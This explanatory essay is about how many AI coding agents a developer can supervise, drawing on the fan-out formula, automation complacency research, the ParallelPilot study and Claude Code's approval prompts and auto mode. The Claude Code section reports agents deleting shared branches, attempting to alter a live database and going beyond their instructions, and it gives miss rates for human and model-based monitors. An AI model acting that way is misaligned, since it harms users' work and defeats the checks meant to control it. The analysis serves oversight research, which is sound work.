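As a hypothetical example, suppose each agent runs alone for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of a developer's time to answer its questions and write its next instruction. The developer can supervise at most 1 + 15/5, or four, agents.

This assumes she can start answering as soon as she opens the session. If she first needs two minutes to remember what the agent was doing, each interaction takes seven minutes, and the limit drops to 1 + 15/7, or about three agents.

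She still hasn't read any code. If she also spends eight minutes reviewing what the agent has produced, each run takes 15 minutes of her time, the same amount of time the agent spent working. She can then keep only two agents busy, with no time left for anything else.

With these two agents she gets through four runs an hour. A third agent would only add idle time, because she would still need 15 minutes for each run. If she skipped the review, she would need only seven minutes a run, and could keep three agents busy and get through about eight runs an hour. A developer under pressure to produce more therefore has a strong incentive to review less.

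Giving the agents longer tasks might seem to solve the problem, since she would have fewer interruptions. But a longer run usually produces more code. Suppose review takes eight minutes for every 15 minutes of agent work, while answering and reorienting still take seven minutes per run. The limit becomes

$$N \le 1 + \frac{T}{7 + \frac{8}{15}T}$$

A 60-minute run needs 32 minutes of review plus the fixed seven minutes, or 39 minutes of attention in all, which allows about 2.5 agents. She could keep two agents busy all the time and a third about half the time. Two-hour runs allow 2.7. As runs get longer, the fixed seven minutes matter less and the limit approaches 1 + 15/8, or about 2.9, so with this much review, no run length lets her keep three agents fully busy.

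To supervise three agents, she has to cut her review time to less than half of their running time. For example, 30-minute runs would be long enough if she needed only four minutes of review for every 15 minutes of agent work. Better tests or simpler changes might save her that time, but reading less carefully would also save it and give the same result in this calculation.

The assumption that review time is proportional to an agent's running time is rough. An agent might spend an hour tracing a fault and then change one line, which the developer can read in a minute. But doubling the size of a change may more than double its review time if its parts affect one another.

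### Agents that wait unnoticed

So far the developer has always turned to an agent as soon as she was free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that real operators don't manage this, and add the resulting delays to the formula. A drone may have to queue while the operator helps another one. It may also wait because he hasn't noticed that it needs him. If $W$ is the total waiting time per cycle, the limit becomes

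$$N \le 1 + \frac{T}{I + W}$$

In the worked example with review, the limit would fall from 2 agents to 1.75 if finished agents sat unnoticed for an average of five minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation in which 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four drones for two half-hour sessions. The drones flew themselves to their targets, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Drones lost far more time waiting for operators to notice a problem (264 seconds on average) than waiting in the queue (35 seconds). Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator wasn't busy with anything else, so overwork alone doesn't explain these delays.

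Including the delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The smallest cut, 36%, was with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected. Operators using another version, which warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but unnoticed problems were the largest source of delay at both levels of workload.

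Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under the basic formula, the operator is always busy. If developers have a similar threshold, the illustrative limit falls from four agents to 2.8, or from two to 1.4 when review is included.

A delay does less harm to a developer's work than to a drone operator's, because a drone may fly into danger while it waits and finished code stays as it is. A developer can therefore open more sessions than the formula allows and let some of them wait. But an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working, and it looks as busy as one that has understood. Olsen and Goodrich noticed the same problem with robots that were moving quickly towards a target but into a dead end.

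Researchers are still revising the formula. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model and reports that it is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. Nobody has yet established typical values of $T$, $I$ and $W$ for coding agents, so the formula is more useful for showing which of them matters than for predicting how many agents a developer can supervise.

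### Three sessions at a time

Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft Research said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most of the group worked with two to four. The most each developer had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who had sent small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

The developers had started extra sessions because they had idle time, but managing those sessions used up that time. All 14 developers said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. One who runs five or six at a time is almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent, and compared it to "doing full-time coding again". Another returned to a session and could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent to do.

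Long and colleagues group these developers' coping strategies into five practices, which they call PILOT: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Planning meant breaking a large goal into small tasks before launching any agents, and gathering the files, constraints and success criteria each agent would need. Many developers also chose one main task to follow closely and checked the rest later.

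To isolate agents, eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that no two agents would change the same code. Two more ran agents in parallel only on separate projects, and the last accepted overlaps and resolved the conflicts afterwards. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. In terms of the formula, the agents weren't independent, so each one increased the attention the others needed.

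Half of the group kept text files of what had been tried and decided in each session, and read them to get back into a task. One person read these files instead of the code. Ten developers arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch between them.

Triaging meant deciding which session to deal with first. Developers mainly looked for signs that an agent had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error or was taking unusually long. They most often missed questions and errors, which stop an agent until someone responds, so they would open a session and find that the agent had been stuck for some time. Cummings and Mitchell measured the same kind of unnoticed delay in drone supervision, but Long and colleagues relied only on developers' reports of how often it happened.

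### Testing a tool for parallel work

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that supports the five practices. A developer gives it a list of tickets (written task descriptions), and an AI model works out which tasks depend on each other and which would change the same files. The model proposes which tasks to run now and which to hold back, and the developer can edit this plan. While the agents run, the tool records and summarises each session. A dashboard shows a card for every task, and the card blinks when the agent asks a question, hits an error or stalls. To answer or to look at the code, the developer still opens the agent's own window.

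In August 2026, 16 people from the same company tested ParallelPilot. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced at it. Each had 20 minutes for a small dating app and another 20 for a small shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot for the other. Long and colleagues varied which app came first and which one people built with ParallelPilot. When using only Copilot, participants could still open several sessions, ask for a plan and keep notes.

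Each app came with six tickets. Two required changes to the same file, two were linked because one depended on the other, and two were independent. One ticket also left a product decision to the developer. The table gives the main results. Its last five rows are participants' ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
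| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tracking every agent took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Switching sessions disrupted my focus | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

With ParallelPilot, participants finished 63% more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at their peak. Fourteen of the 16 finished all six tickets, compared with eight without it. The real difference in speed may be larger, because anyone who finished all six early had nothing left to do. Six of the eight people who started with ParallelPilot also said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it.

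But participants didn't have to review the code, manage pull requests or merge anything, with or without the tool. The researchers checked the recordings and the resulting code to confirm that each ticket reported as finished matched a real change. They didn't measure how accurately people verified the code or how well they understood it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people check code better or worse with three agents than with two.

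Leaving out review also makes the gain in speed look larger than it would be in normal work. Participants took about 3.7 minutes per ticket without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If they had then spent three minutes reviewing each ticket, one after another, the gain would have been about 27% instead of 63%. With eight minutes of review, it would have been about 14%. These estimates are rough because a developer can review one ticket while agents work on others, but faster coding still helps less when review takes longer.

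With ParallelPilot, participants noticed much more reliably when an agent needed them, but they felt hardly more able to correct it. The study had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The interviews afterwards suggest that the difference arose because a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but developers have to look at the code to know whether its approach is sound. One participant was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely with ParallelPilot, because the plan encouraged them to keep going. Nine participants saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without.

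Some of the effort that ParallelPilot saved had been useful. Two participants said that when they switched between sessions without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. With the dashboard they no longer had to do this, which another participant described as "giving up my internal representation". The one person who preferred working without ParallelPilot complained about the setup time and about not thinking as hard. These comments come from a few people after 20 minutes of use, but they suggest a trade-off in the formula. A developer can reduce $I$ by reading a summary instead of working out the state of the code, but she may then know less when she has to step in.

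The short sessions probably also made switching look easier than it is, because nobody had to return to an agent after a meeting or to a decision from the day before. Long and colleagues tested the whole tool at once, so they can't say which part produced the gain. People whose ratings of coordination improved more tended to show larger gains in tickets per minute, while improvements in monitoring ratings correlated only with how efficient people felt. Better planning may therefore explain more of the extra output than the dashboard does, although a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence.

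### What practitioners choose

Experienced developers have settled on very different numbers of agents. The programmer Simon Willison was sceptical of parallel agents at first because he could hardly keep up with reviewing the output of one. He later changed his mind because he found he could hand over a growing number of research and maintenance tasks without much distraction from his main work. In a post that Gergely quotes, he says he can still review and finish only one significant change at a time.

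How many agents a developer can supervise depends on the tasks. In *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”*, Willison describes running six agents at once to update six plugins for Datasette, his data-publishing software. All six had the same instructions, including one to report anything notable in how the plugin's release files had changed. He had little to remember when he switched windows, and he knew what to look for. Six agents on unrelated features would have needed much more of his attention. A few months later, he lost track of a whole feature and couldn't remember which copy of the code it was in. He recovered it from an agent's session logs and called his condition "parallel agent psychosis".

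Peter Steinberger, another developer Willison quotes, runs between three and eight agents in a grid of windows, most of them working in the same folder. He has tried giving each agent its own copy of the code, but always returns to the shared folder because he finds it fastest. Most of the developers at Microsoft Research kept their agents apart instead. Steinberger may be good at choosing tasks that don't conflict, or he may find conflicts easy to fix, but he offers no measurements.

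Gergely wrote in 2025 that the only people he had heard of using parallel agents successfully were senior engineers or above. He noted that such engineers often review two to five streams of work already and can tell when code they didn't write is correct. In the formula, this experience would reduce the time per review. He also wondered whether parallel agents make people more productive or only make them feel more productive.

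Developers can run many more agents if they hand the supervision over to software. The software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for about a week to build a web browser, with some agents planning the tasks and another judging after each cycle whether the project was finished. Willison got the browser to run and found that it displayed pages mostly correctly, with obvious glitches. Software did most of the supervising, so the project doesn't show that one person can supervise hundreds of agents.

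In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) puts his own ceiling at three or four parallel sessions. He can run six, but he ends up with more code he is willing to merge without a second look when he runs three and reviews them well. Part of his attention stays on a session he hasn't checked for 20 minutes, in case something has gone wrong. He also has to remember how far he trusts each agent, and if he loses track, he rereads everything that agent has produced. According to Osmani, Willison says that running four agents in parallel leaves him worn out for the day by 11 a.m.

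Time spent rereading counts toward $I$, but the formula leaves out the effect of worrying about one agent while working with another. That worry makes a developer less productive without taking up separate time, so she may reach her limit while she still has time to spare according to the formula.

Osmani thinks the size of each task matters more than the number of agents. Two agents on new architectural problems tire him more than four on well-defined migrations. For a two-hour session with three agents, he chooses tasks that will finish within the session and that he can review in half an hour each. If each agent ran for two hours and needed only half an hour of his attention, the formula would allow five. He stops at three or four, which leaves some room for questions, reorientation and fatigue.

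Geoffrey Litt, whom Willison also quotes, avoids most of the problem by not trying to keep his agents busy. He compares himself to a surgeon who does the important work while a team prepares for it. His agents write documentation, fix clearly specified bugs or make a first attempt at a large change, which he often uses only as a sketch. They can work through lunch or overnight, and he looks at the results when he wants to. Because he doesn't mind if agents are idle, the fan-out formula hardly limits how many he can use, though he still has to review whatever he keeps.

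Osmani recommends that developers who want to find their limit start with one agent fewer than feels right and watch the quality of their reviews. When a developer's confidence in what she is accepting starts to drop, she has reached her limit for that session. This works only if she notices the drop. Osmani describes mornings that begin well with two agents and end with four, by which time the developer feels productive but is accepting output without careful review.

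## Why checking weakens when automation is usually right

A developer may accept an agent's work without reading it because she is tired or short of time, or because the work has nearly always been fine. People check an automated system less when it is usually right, especially when they have other tasks. This is called automation complacency, and psychologists measured it in simulated cockpits about three decades before developers had coding agents.

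### Monitoring as one task among several

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice when an automated system fails. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic monitor watched for malfunctions. The monitor missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

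For some participants, the monitor caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant monitor were noticing substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the monitor was constant.

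The failures therefore can't have been hard to see. People missed them when they also had an aircraft to fly and had no recent reason to check the monitor. A good record isn't the whole explanation, because the "constant" monitors included some that were consistently poor. People seem to check less when a monitor's performance is steady, whether good or poor, than when it changes.

A developer who watches one agent is roughly like the people who only monitored, and one who runs three is closer to those who also had to fly. Even the developer with one agent is probably worse at catching errors than the people who only monitored, because anyone who looks at a gauge can see that it's wrong, while a wrong line of code may take several minutes of reasoning to spot.

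A coding agent is harder to classify as constant or changeable. An agent that writes a good test and then misreads a simple request is changeable, which should keep its user alert. As agents improve, their visible mistakes become rarer and they behave more like the constant monitor. If the cockpit result carries over, developers will check less carefully as agents get better and will be more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

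In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They connect it with automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to an automated aid's output. This bias leads to errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's bad advice. A developer makes an error of omission if she never tries the invoice export for a customer with no invoices because the tests passed. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and it can affect teams as well as individuals, so a colleague who reviews her pull request may be swayed by the same passing tests.

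One remedy with support is for the system to hand control back to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that this improves their monitoring. The Reddit commenter who periodically rewrites risky code without the agent may be getting the same benefit.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge's argument about factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) also fits coding agents well. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to automate, plus watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

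An operator who has been monitoring an automated system is badly placed to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over then requires more skill than usual, but skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. The operator also lacks the current knowledge of the system that comes from doing the work. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A developer who opens a session after an hour and finds a broken feature has to build up the same kind of knowledge while the agent waits.

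Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The people who did well at pure monitoring in the cockpit experiments worked in 30-minute sessions, so their attention may not have had time to lapse. Making operators keep a log to show that they are paying attention doesn't necessarily help, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

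Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the plant's operator has an "impossible task". The operator must check decisions that were given to a computer because it makes them better than a person can. They can't follow those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. When the operator disagrees with the computer, they have no good way to tell which is right.

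Checking an agent's code is difficult but possible. A finished change stays the same while the developer reads it, and she can run it to see what happens. Her judgement is also not yet generally worse than the agent's, especially about what the customer wants. But she learned to judge code mostly by writing it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators whose skills later generations wouldn't have. She also worried that the most successful systems might need the most operator training, because people so rarely had to step in. Today's senior engineers, who seem to manage parallel agents best, also learned their skills before agents existed.

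### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

Research on visual search, which is separate from the work on complacency, finds that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't relying on automation. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

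In the 1% condition, 12 observers each saw 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which contained a tool. Each picture stayed on the screen until the observer answered. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that this differs from older vigilance experiments, where the signal appeared only briefly. Like these pictures, an agent's request for permission stays on the screen until the developer responds, so the search experiments are the closer comparison.

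Suppose agents send a developer 1,000 permission requests and she should refuse 10 of them, the same 1% rate. If she missed 7% of the bad requests, she would approve 0.7 of them on average. At the 30% miss rate, she would approve three. She could be equally able to recognise a bad request in both cases, yet approve about four times as many because the other 990 requests were harmless.

The effect may be larger when targets are rarer still. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Each kind of dangerous request from a coding agent is also rare, and a developer may never have seen one that would erase a colleague's work or publish a password.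 If 10 of 10,000 requests were bad and she caught 27% of them, she would approve about seven bad requests.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people miss rare targets. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) suggest, among other explanations, that people may stop searching too early or require stronger evidence before reporting a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Some misses may also be slips of the hand, since observers in one set of experiments often caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A developer who clicks "approve" by reflex may realise her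 mistake just as quickly, but the command may already have run.

The effect isn't universal. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The effect may also be weaker in code review than in permission requests, because surely more than one in a hundred of agents' code changes contains a fault.

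Obvious precautions have done little to help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an attempt by Wolfe and others to improve the detection of rare targets with seven changes to the task, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. The only change that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but this also made people report more targets that weren't there. Adding a second approver, or a button that can't be clicked for five seconds, might therefore help less than a team expects.

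### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code's permission prompts were a large, unplanned test of these ideas. In March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, the default setting required approval for every file the agent wrote and every shell command it ran. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, which can list the contents of a folder or erase them. To repair the invoice export, the agent might ask to edit the loop, add a test and run the tests several times, all of which are harmless.

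Coding agents occasionally take or attempt harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. The post reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

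Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click without reading. On its own, it suggests very little. In the example with 1,000 requests, a perfect reviewer would approve 990 of them, or 99%. One who missed three of the 10 bad requests would approve 99.3%, and one who never read anything would approve 100%. Real users refused about 30 in every 1,000. If only 10 in 1,000 were dangerous, at least 20 of those refusals were for some other reason, such as a harmless command the user didn't want. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have grown careless, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may come from different groups of users. (A silent approval of a pull request is hard to interpret for the same reason.)

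The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. A plan is also much more likely than a single command to contain something worth changing, and the search experiments suggest that people look harder when they often find something.

To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything dangerous. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%. At that rate, the developer in the example would approve between eight and nine of the 10 bad requests.

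The testers did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is what complacency and the prevalence effect would both predict, but it explains only a small part of the result, since 83% of the commands got through even near the start. (If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the decline is partly a difference between people.)

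Something else must account for most of the misses, but the experiment doesn't show what. The testers weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command destroyed it. Some may not have recognised the command as dangerous. Wolfe and colleagues could rule out a similar explanation because their observers found 93% of the tools when tools were common. Anthropic describes no comparable group that saw dangerous commands often or knew to look for them. It also published the study to justify a change to its product. The 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on code they care about, but the true figure would have to be much higher for the prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

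The change made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved, but allowed six that the testers caught. In an earlier, harder test on 52 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions, it missed 17%. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode might be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

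Auto mode removes a task that people do badly, but it still leaves some decisions to the user. If the checking model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. She then has to make decisions after a long stretch of making none, which is the situation Bainbridge described. But these requests are much more likely to be dangerous than the usual one in a hundred, so she should find it easier to take them seriously. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger. She also doesn't see the actions that the model wrongly allows.

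### Less checking, or a different kind

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode became the default. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

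Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

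These figures fit two explanations. As developers gain experience, they may learn that the agent is usually right and stop checking. Or they may stop approving each step and watch for signs of trouble instead, stepping in only when it matters. Anthropic favours the second explanation. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a commentary on the same data, also concludes that the situation is more nuanced than nobody reviewing anything.

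The rise in interruptions is the best evidence for the second account, because it would be hard to explain if experienced users had simply stopped looking. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In a further 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Some interruptions had little to do with oversight: in 7% of cases users already had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and the published breakdown doesn't separate new users from experienced ones.

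But interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request. Once she turns off approval prompts, she can only stop it mid-task by interrupting, so she will interrupt more often even if she is no more vigilant. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more human input.

The averages also don't show whether the same users both let sessions run without approval and interrupt the agent. Over 40% of experienced users' sessions ran without approval. If most of the interruptions came in the other sessions, the averages would combine some users who supervise closely with others who hardly supervise at all.

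It is also uncertain whether experience changed anyone, because people who use an agent heavily may have trusted it more from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750.

Other data from the study give mixed evidence on whether people pay less attention. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People may be less involved in complex tasks because there are too many steps to approve. Within Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August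 and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better agents need fewer interventions, so this fall doesn't necessarily mean people paid less attention.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to know when the agent was wrong as well as when users interrupted it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake and an experienced user interrupts 90 turns. If she is watching well, most of those 90 will contain a serious mistake, but if she interrupts at random, only about nine will, even though the interruption rate is 9% in both cases.

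Researchers would have to follow the same users from their first sessions onwards, with separate figures for sessions that ran without approval, for times when one agent was running, and for times when several were. The cockpit experiments predict that people will catch fewer mistakes when several agents are running. Researchers would also have to count mistakes that developers let pass during the run but caught when reviewing the finished code, because leaving all the checking until the end is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose work can be undone.

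Planting mistakes would be the clearest way to test whether experienced users catch fewer errors or just check differently. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage to measure how many the screeners find. A coding agent could occasionally propose a harmless but plainly wrong change in a developer's own project, and tell her about the mistake if she accepted it. If experienced users caught as many of these mistakes as new users did, only their way of checking would have changed. The feedback might also improve their checking, as it did in the search experiments, though they would probably start rejecting more good work too.

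## Effort as developers feel it and as it is measured

Osmani advises developers to run fewer agents once their confidence in the output drops, which assumes they can tell how well they are concentrating. People may be poor judges of this. In one experiment, students who read code with an AI assistant reacted more slowly to a simple signal, a sign of extra mental load, but didn't rate the work as significantly harder. In another, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but thought they had saved time.

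### Measuring load with a second task

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured cognitive load by how quickly participants responded to a second task. A small motor on the participant's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and she pressed a button on her thumb when she felt it. Responding takes little thought but some attention, so she responds later when the main task is using most of her attention. Researchers have long used this method to measure how much a device distracts a driver. Vibration suits code reading because participants can feel it without looking away from the code.

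The participants were 20 students from Java courses at Colorado State University. Each read six short programs, two of about 30 lines, two of about 45 and two of about 70. For one program of each length, they could ask Google's Gemini chatbot any question, in a browser on a second screen. After reading each program, they answered four multiple-choice questions about it without the chatbot. The code stayed visible during the quiz, but a limit of two to three minutes discouraged them from putting off the reading until then. After each quiz, they completed the NASA-TLX (a standard set of workload ratings) and answered a single question on how difficult the task had been.

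On tasks with the chatbot, students took 11.2% longer to press the button when they felt a vibration. For a student who normally responds in half a second, that is a delay of 56 milliseconds. This doesn't mean that students worked 11.2% harder, because nobody can convert reaction time into an amount of effort. They also missed slightly more vibrations, responding to 93% with the chatbot and 97% without it.

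Typing a question to the chatbot could by itself have slowed the button presses, so White and colleagues excluded the periods when students were typing. The difference would have been 13.5% if they had included those periods.

Reaction times were 12.7% longer with the chatbot while students were reading, which is easily explained by their having to question it and decide whether to believe it as well as understand the code. But reaction times were still 6.9% longer during the quiz, when the chatbot was gone and nobody was typing. White and colleagues think students who had relied on the chatbot understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. About a quarter of the participants described relying on its explanations instead of the code, and one "almost exclusively read the LLM output". The experiment can't rule out other causes, such as tiredness from the busier reading phase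 or students still thinking about the conversation.

The extra load brought no visible benefit. Students averaged 3.22 correct answers out of four with the chatbot and 3.23 without it. Both averages were so high that the quiz could hardly have detected an improvement, and the chatbot might help more with harder code. A student who is thinking harder about a program will also respond more slowly to the motor, so more load isn't always bad.

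### Did the students notice?

Despite the paper's title, the students didn't rate the tasks with AI as significantly easier or harder on either questionnaire (p = 0.18 for the NASA-TLX and 0.16 for the question on difficulty). White and colleagues conclude that students were unaware of the extra load. This is plausible, because people can adapt to a second task without noticing the effort it takes, and a questionnaire records only what they remember afterwards.

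Part of the gap between felt and measured load may be statistical, though. The researchers had 8,048 reaction times but at most 120 answers to each questionnaire, one per student per task, so a small rise in felt effort could easily have gone undetected. They also averaged the NASA-TLX ratings, which cover factors such as time pressure and frustration as well as mental demand, and averaging would have diluted a change in mental demand alone. The reaction times are decent evidence that the chatbot added load, but the evidence that students failed to notice it is weaker.

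People notice some kinds of load. Participants in Mark and colleagues' study reported more stress and effort when a supervisor kept interrupting them, and those in Pu and colleagues' study rated mental demand twice as high with Sidecar. Glancing between a program and its explanation is a smaller disturbance and may be easier to overlook.

Half of the students had rarely or never used a language model, so unfamiliarity may account for some of the effect. Professionals also tend to have AI tools inside their code editor instead of on a second screen. None of the students was supervising an agent. The closest match in agent work is probably reviewing, where a developer has to compare code she didn't write with the agent's account of it.

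### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

People misjudge time as well as effort, though time is easier to measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

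Each programmer listed real tasks, most of them taking up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, the programmer could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent.

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. To get this figure, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

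$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $F$ is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ come from the data, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The change due to AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$, so a slowdown of 19% means that $\beta$ is about 0.17. A plain comparison of average times gives 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the equation corrects for this.

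The programmers reported their own times, and their reports were reliable. For tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the reported times and 25% by the length of the recordings. So the programmers knew how long their tasks had taken, but were wrong about how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A programmer who knows she spent 119 minutes and believes AI saved her 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

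AI didn't slow the developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings. They could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they overestimated how much it helped overall.

### Where the extra time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about 10 seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

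Tasks took longer with AI, so the same share of time represents more minutes. Newman (2025) accounts for this in *Not So Fast*, an analysis of the trial, and finds considerably more idle time with AI but roughly the same amount of time spent testing and debugging. Prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than the programmers saved on coding and searching. Newman also notes that the labelled recordings leave out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, partly because short videos were cheaper to label. The proportions may have been quite different on those tasks.

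When the screen is idle, the programmer may be thinking about the design or looking at her phone, and the screen doesn't show which. Newman suggests that waiting for AI makes people lose flow. If so, waits would account for more lost time than the 4% that programmers spent on them, because they would also cause some of the idle time.

The programmers may still have been right that AI made the work easier. One said it "felt like less effort" and another that he "didn't really think about some of the problems", though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Goedecke, in a commentary on the trial, suggests that this sense of ease and the additional idle time may help explain why people believed they were faster. A task that takes less effort could well seem shorter than it was.

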